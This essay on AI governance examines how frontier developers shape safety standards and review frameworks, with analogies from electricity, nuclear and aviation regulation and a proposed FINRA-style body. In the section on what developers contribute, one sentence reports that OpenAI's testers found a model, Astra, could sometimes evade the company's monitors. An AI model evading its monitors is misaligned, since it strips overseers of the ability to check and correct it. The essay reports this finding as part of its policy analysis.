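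In February 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Members sign a research agreement and contribute expertise to working groups on subjects such as red-teaming, but NIST decides what goes into its documents. Membership alone shows very little about a company's influence on those documents, because one member might supply a test that NIST adopts while another contributes little.

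In 2025 NIST began a trial of "zero drafts", which it writes with public input and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. The drafts could reduce the advantage of a company that arrives with a finished policy, because a standards committee would have another text to work from.

Developers can also agree on practices before a public body is involved. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes its members' shared views on subjects such as capability thresholds and safety testing. Unlike an ISO committee, it doesn't need the agreement of consumer groups or national delegations.

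The Forum's documents are voluntary, but a standards committee or government with little experience of frontier models may find them a convenient first draft. To show this, a researcher would need to find an idea that appeared in a Forum document before it appeared in the official text, and then rule out a common source. The second step would be difficult because many of the Forum's ideas come from its members' own safety frameworks, which are already public.

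### The joint edits of July 2026

Developers had a more exclusive role in the US government's scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. Officials consulted them before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that on 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI, on the planned order.

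The length of the review was still undecided at that point. ANI's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026), citing CNN, reports that one draft proposed 90 days, while some companies wanted about 14. The order signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Company pressure is a likely reason for the change from the 90-day draft, but officials may also have had several drafts in circulation and their own doubts about such a long delay.

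The order left the details to a separate framework. In July the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies returned joint edits. This account comes from The Information, which cited three people familiar with the matter, and is summarised by 杨 in *特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reports that the three companies gave feedback before the August deadline.

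The companies did more than attend, since they jointly proposed changes to the text. This does not show that officials accepted any of the changes. Neither the draft nor the edits are public, so it is unclear whether the companies wanted to rewrite the main conditions or only correct a few technical terms.

Other companies saw the framework later. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* (The Information) that officials had invited companies to review a completed version on 4 August. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies among those that attended, but calls the text the "current draft". According to 高, participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The copy in the government's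 records is dated 31 July, four days before the meeting, so most of these companies probably saw it too late to change much.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes critics' fears that the secrecy could give some companies a head start. By mid-October it was still unclear who had access to the framework, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

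As with the shorter review period, it is hard to prove that lobbying led to the exemption for open models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned against early restrictions on such models, but the Trump administration had already promised to encourage open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so it might have exempted them anyway.

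## Arguments for and against developers drafting standards

A standards committee may need people who have trained frontier models to avoid requiring a test that doesn't work. But if developers make up the whole committee, they might require a test that all of them already pass.

### What developers can contribute

Supporters of participation point out that only developers know how a model behaved during training, which tests gave misleading results and which safeguards users got around. OpenAI's testers, for example, found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors. An outside committee would have to get that finding from OpenAI or repeat the work with less access. In a paper abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are poorly suited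 to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging developers' safeguards.

Developers can also say which requirements are feasible. A committee might propose that they rerun every dangerous-capability test whenever they change a model. If the full set takes two weeks and the model changes every three days, a developer could not finish one round before the next was due. An engineer who runs these tests could suggest a short set for small changes and the full set for large ones.

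The best reply is that a committee can get this knowledge without giving developers a vote. It can question their engineers, ask for test results and invite comments on drafts, then decide without them. NIST worked roughly this way on its AI Risk Management Framework. However, developers may not volunteer problems that the committee doesn't know to ask about, and outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that a test would cost too much. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to hear from them at every stage, but a much weaker reason to let them edit the text or vote on it.

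### Adoption and speed

Companies may also be more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study by the research organisation RAND, examined seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then compared four ways to improve security at frontier developers:

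| Approach | Level of security | Likely compliance | Keeps the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Low |
| Approval to sell AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

Mitch and colleagues think an industry-run scheme could give companies a sense of ownership, and that its requirements would reflect how developers work. But companies could refuse to join, and the scheme might relax its requirements to attract them. The researchers' ratings are judgments, so they don't prove that one approach works better. The chemical industry provides some evidence against the ownership argument, because it wrote Responsible Care itself and did not cut pollution any faster as a result.

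Speed is one argument for letting developers draft standards, and it appears in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, agrees that companies can write rules faster and more expertly than an agency, but doubts that they would do so without pressure. He expects an industry body to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop, unless its members believe that the government will otherwise write the next set. Companies that draft standards can also delay the ones they don't want.

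### How developers could weaken a standard

Critics worry that developers will choose requirements they already meet. For example, three developers' models might refuse 90%, 93% and 98% of dangerous requests in the same test. They could easily agree on a minimum of 90%, because none of them would have to change anything. If attackers made 10,000 attempts, a model at that minimum would help with 1,000, compared with 200 for the best model. The developers could also choose an easier test, such as one with single questions instead of long conversations.

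Defenders of developer-drafted standards can reply that current performance is a sensible starting point. If no company can meet a limit, regulators must either block every release or ignore the limit. A committee could start at 90% and raise the minimum each year, but developers would still have a reason to keep the increases small. Someone other than the developers should therefore set the schedule, and the committee should publish all three scores so that outsiders can see that it chose the lowest.

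Large developers could also write rules that mainly hurt small ones. A testing requirement that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, but 20% from one with $100 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California and New York largely do, but a small company could still train a dangerous model.

Companies can use safety standards against competitors, as American makers of steel electrical conduit did in 1980. They recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in the association's electrical code. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel conduit maker immunity from antitrust law. Many American standards bodies now limit the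 share of seats that any one interest can hold, but this helps only if members disclose who pays them.

Respected participants can also make a weak standard look stronger than it is. A legislator who sees that universities, consumer groups and developers took part may conclude that the problem is under control, even if the critics lost every important vote. Supporters can reply that a weak standard is better than nothing and that a committee can strengthen it later. That is true only if the standard did not keep a stricter law from passing, which is rarely possible to know.

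### When a technical choice affects people's rights

The AI Act leaves European standards committees with decisions that aren't purely technical. A committee can work out how to compare the rates at which a hiring tool selects men and women. But it also has to decide how large a difference to allow, and expertise in statistics doesn't determine what is fair. If a tool selects 30% of men, a minimum ratio of 0.8 would let it select as few as 24% of women, while a ratio of 0.95 would require at least 28.5%.

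Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, argue that the public should have more say in the decisions made when setting standards. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their report. They think the existing process works well for making products compatible and for basic health and safety, but is much less suitable for protecting fundamental rights because it lacks public scrutiny and lets well-resourced companies shape standards to suit themselves.

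Yeung and Shaw propose two tracks. CEN and CENELEC would keep writing the kinds of standards they handle well. The European Commission would take charge where a provider's interests conflict with those of the people its product affects, or where the subject is politically disputed, and would issue common specifications after a more open process. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* makes the related argument that democracies already delegate some decisions to experts, as with central banks, but that these experts should be free from undue influence, draw on a wide range of expertise and remain accountable to the public.

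*Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, gives the best reason for caution. Harmonised standards go through established steps, including consultation and member states' approval of the Commission's request, whereas the procedure for drafting common specifications is unclear. The Commission could consult the same companies, with fewer rules about whom else it must consult.

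Subjects would also be hard to sort into the two tracks. An X-ray model that misses more collapsed lungs in women than in men raises questions of both basic safety and discrimination. Yeung and Shaw accept that the criteria need more work. Their main point still seems right, because a committee whose members mostly come from industry has no special authority to decide how much unfairness job applicants should accept.

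### The study of 27 capture mechanisms

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways companies can gain influence over AI regulation. Some are direct, such as lobbying, private meetings with regulators and hiring former officials. Others are indirect, such as exaggerating what a technology can do. One of the 27 is "standard setting in consortia", in which companies use a friendly group to set practices without involving other affected parties.

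The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from articles that experts had collected for the project. They sampled the other 75 from Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act, after narrowing 24,629 search results to 181 relevant stories. Two people labelled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They recorded 249 instances across 89 of the articles.

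This doesn't mean that companies have captured 89% of AI policy. Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 articles that experts had collected but in only about two of the 75 from Reuters, so the way the researchers chose articles made a large difference. The labels also involved a lot of judgment. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

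The list also includes conduct that may not affect any rule, such as complaining in public about unfair treatment or ignoring copyright law. Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation", which they found in 16 articles. A company can make that argument out of self-interest and still be right about a particular rule.

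Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed regulation. News reports could also miss the most important cases, because journalists rarely see who edits a clause in a committee. The study gives investigators a good checklist, but its counts can't support the researchers' conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews about JTC 21 and the published drafts of the Code of Practice are more useful evidence on standards, because they show what particular people wanted and how the text changed.

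### Antitrust law and the September 2026 lawsuit

Developers who draft a standard together are competitors making an agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. A shared method for testing whether models can hack computers would probably be legal. A promise by the leading developers not to release better models before June would be much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

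On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent all such subscribers nationwide.

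*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' complaint that the companies tried to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for regulation. They cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

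The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements on the same day are weak evidence of one. But the case concerns a real problem for careful developers, because rivals may overtake them if they pause alone and customers may sue if they arrange a joint pause.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust law may deter useful cooperation, including joint testing and sharing information about risks. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* contends that American developers are not working together to stop foreign competitors from copying their models' abilities, an example of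 the cooperation that may be lost. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the antitrust agencies in May for safe harbours covering joint work on safety and cybersecurity.

Others suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and permission to agree limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In Congress, however, some senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add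 AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

*AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) collects antitrust experts' views on whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned about the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another suggested that a standards body could deal with safety concerns under current law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

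One expert disputed that courts could excuse a restraint on competition for improving safety. In a 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. By the same reasoning, developers couldn't justify a joint slowdown just by showing that competition makes AI less safe.

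Guidance would probably be enough for drafting standards. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not stop private lawsuits like the one filed in September, but a shared test is fairly easy to defend in court. But if Congress thinks a slowdown is necessary, it would do better to require one by law than to let the largest developers decide how long it should last and whom it should bind.

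### Electricity standards

American electricity companies used to write their own reliability standards, and compliance was voluntary. In August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada after power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees. An inquiry by the two governments found that companies had violated the standards and recommended making them compulsory, which Congress did in 2005.

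The electricity industry helps write its own reliability standards through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Power companies, large customers and others vote on drafts in separate groups. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves a standard or sends it back. Approved standards are binding, and a serious violation can bring a penalty of more than $1 million a day.

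This arrangement can work quickly when FERC sets a deadline. In April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at a California substation. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC met the deadline.

Without such an order, the industry moved much more slowly on cold weather. Power plants froze in Texas and neighbouring states in 2011, and an official inquiry recommended better preparation for winter. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. In February 2021 plants froze again, more than 4 million Texas homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. FERC approved the first compulsory cold-weather standards that August. Ten years of voluntary guidance had not been enough, though NERC was not solely to blame, because Texas could have imposed its own requirements earlier.

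The electricity case is probably the best evidence that companies can help draft useful rules, as long as a regulator can order a standard, reject a bad one and punish violations. But Thomas notes that even FERC, which can demand a standard on a particular subject, can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate.

AI developers that draft their own standards would be harder to supervise than electricity companies that do the same. Engineers understand how power lines fail, and the public notices blackouts, whereas tests for dangerous AI are immature and people outside a company may never learn of a failure. Electricity companies also compete less directly, and many can recover the cost of safety from their customers.

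### Nuclear peer review

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, it sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant. INPO grades the plants and shares the results with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face their peers. The grades can also affect a plant's insurance costs.

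Peer reviewers from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) bring practical knowledge that government inspectors may lack, and workers may speak more openly to them because INPO keeps its detailed reports confidential. Operators have a strong reason to take part, since a serious accident at one plant could lead to the closure of others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO with its own inspectors at the plants and can shut a plant down.

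A serious problem can get past both layers of inspection. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had been corroding the reactor vessel's lid for years and had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

Some of this applies to AI, since there are only a few frontier developers and an accident at one could bring stricter rules for all of them. But nuclear operators mostly sold power in separate areas when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked. An AI developer that let in reviewers from OpenAI or Google could give away secrets worth billions of dollars. Developers could use independent experts instead, but this would remove much of the pressure that comes from facing one's peers. Either kind of review would still need an authority like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can force a shutdown when a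 company ignores its reviewers.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Some Boeing employees check aircraft designs for the FAA, doing a regulator's work while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA could not check every part of an aircraft without far more staff, and Boeing's engineers know the design better than anyone else.

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react in about four seconds, and the company did not tell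 the FAA about the test.

The investigators also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the employees who did this delegated work reported feeling undue pressure. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who does the work and prohibited companies from interfering with the employees doing it.

The Boeing employees checked whether a design met the FAA's rules but did not write those rules, so the case is only indirect evidence about developers drafting standards. It is a more direct warning about AI developers that run their own safety tests and report the results, because a regulator that depends on a company for information may not know what the company has left out. The FAA could also ground Boeing's aircraft, while an AI developer following voluntary standards may not face a regulator with similar power.

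### Which remedies would help

Several remedies would let developers contribute while limiting their control:

| Remedy | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published membership | Outsiders could see who pays each participant | Companies could still dominate the committee |
| Paid seats for public-interest groups | Small organisations could do the work and vote | Companies could outvote them |
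| Independent chairs | Developers would not control the text | The chairs would still depend on developers for information |
| A regulator's power to reject a standard | A weak text would not gain legal force | There might be no standard for years |
| A regulator's power to rewrite a standard | Companies could not block a rule by delaying it | The regulator might lack expertise or act for political reasons |

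Publishing the membership of committees is the easiest of these measures to carry out and to justify. JTC 21 could name its experts, their employers and any clients with an interest in the standard without changing how it works. This would not fix an imbalance, but it could settle arguments about whether one exists. Publishing who proposed each change and why the committee accepted it would be even more useful.

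Public-interest groups need money to take part in drafting, since a trade union with one part-time expert can't follow ten drafts. They also need votes, because without one even a well-funded group can only try to persuade those who have them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommends more help for outside experts who contribute to standards. It also suggests that a planned AI benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly.

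Independent chairs control the text, which matters a great deal at the first draft. The Code of Practice had such chairs, yet its list of compulsory risks shrank after developers complained. The chairs may have had good legal reasons, but they should have to explain each major change publicly. Private meetings with developers would also be less concerning if the chairs published the requests they received.

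A regulator's power to reject drafts has some effect even before it is formally used. The European Commission's first assessment of the AI Act standards found that they needed many fixes, according to MLex's *AI Act standard setters' work needs many fixes*. But the Commission could not make companies comply with a standard that didn't exist, and the law's start date was postponed.

The European Commission's power to write common specifications should have put pressure on the standards bodies. However, MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials were not considering such specifications, and CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* describes a plan for non-binding guidelines instead. This threat works only if the standards bodies believe the Commission might carry it out. Regulators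 should therefore have the staff to write a basic rule themselves and a fixed date for starting.

### A self-regulatory body like the one in finance

In July 2026 US officials considered a plan that would combine several of these remedies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Claims Journal (2026). FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for American securities brokers and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA, and the new body would also have reported to it. Technology companies and Wall Street firms would have had a larger role in setting safety standards, but it was unclear how the body would test models or who would pay for it.

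Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published a similar proposal that week. He wanted independent technical experts, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to review models. The leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised it. Their support could mean that the plan was practical, or that they expected to have a lot of influence over it.

Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, explains how to limit that influence. Membership would be compulsory for American developers above a certain size, and a government supervisor would set the threshold so that large companies couldn't use it against small ones. Independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so if everyone votes, the industry side needs the votes of two public governors to win a majority. Thomas would also require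 candidates for independent seats to have the support of both groups. This requirement might produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let the industry block a tough critic.

The supervisor would approve every rule, demand new ones by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. In this respect it would be stronger than FERC. Staff would test models that developers use only internally, which no American regulator does now. Thomas estimates that good engineers cost about $1 million a year each, more than the government normally pays. He would raise the money from companies that sell computing power, so that the body would not depend on a few developers for funding.

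The plan's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they can't replace public oversight. FINRA and its predecessor never uncovered Bernard Madoff's huge investment fraud, although the SEC missed it too. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standards and audits but not a regulator that the White House controls.

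Cato Institute (2026) argues that the more power a private body has over companies, the more closely the government must supervise it to satisfy the US Constitution. This supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeal court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

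This is a serious drawback, but it need not affect all of the body's work equally. The body could publish a new test within days and wait for approval before making it compulsory. A supervisor could allow an emergency order to pause a dangerous model for a week, then review the order before any longer suspension. The larger risk is that the supervisor would lack enough technical staff and have to trust the industry's account, much as the FAA trusted Boeing's. The SEC has supervised private regulators for decades, but Thomas doubts that the SEC could evaluate a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

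A full version would need an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that the president could start sooner by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can protect certain voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from developers that followed the new body's standards. The accord that President Trump signed with developers in September includes neither step.
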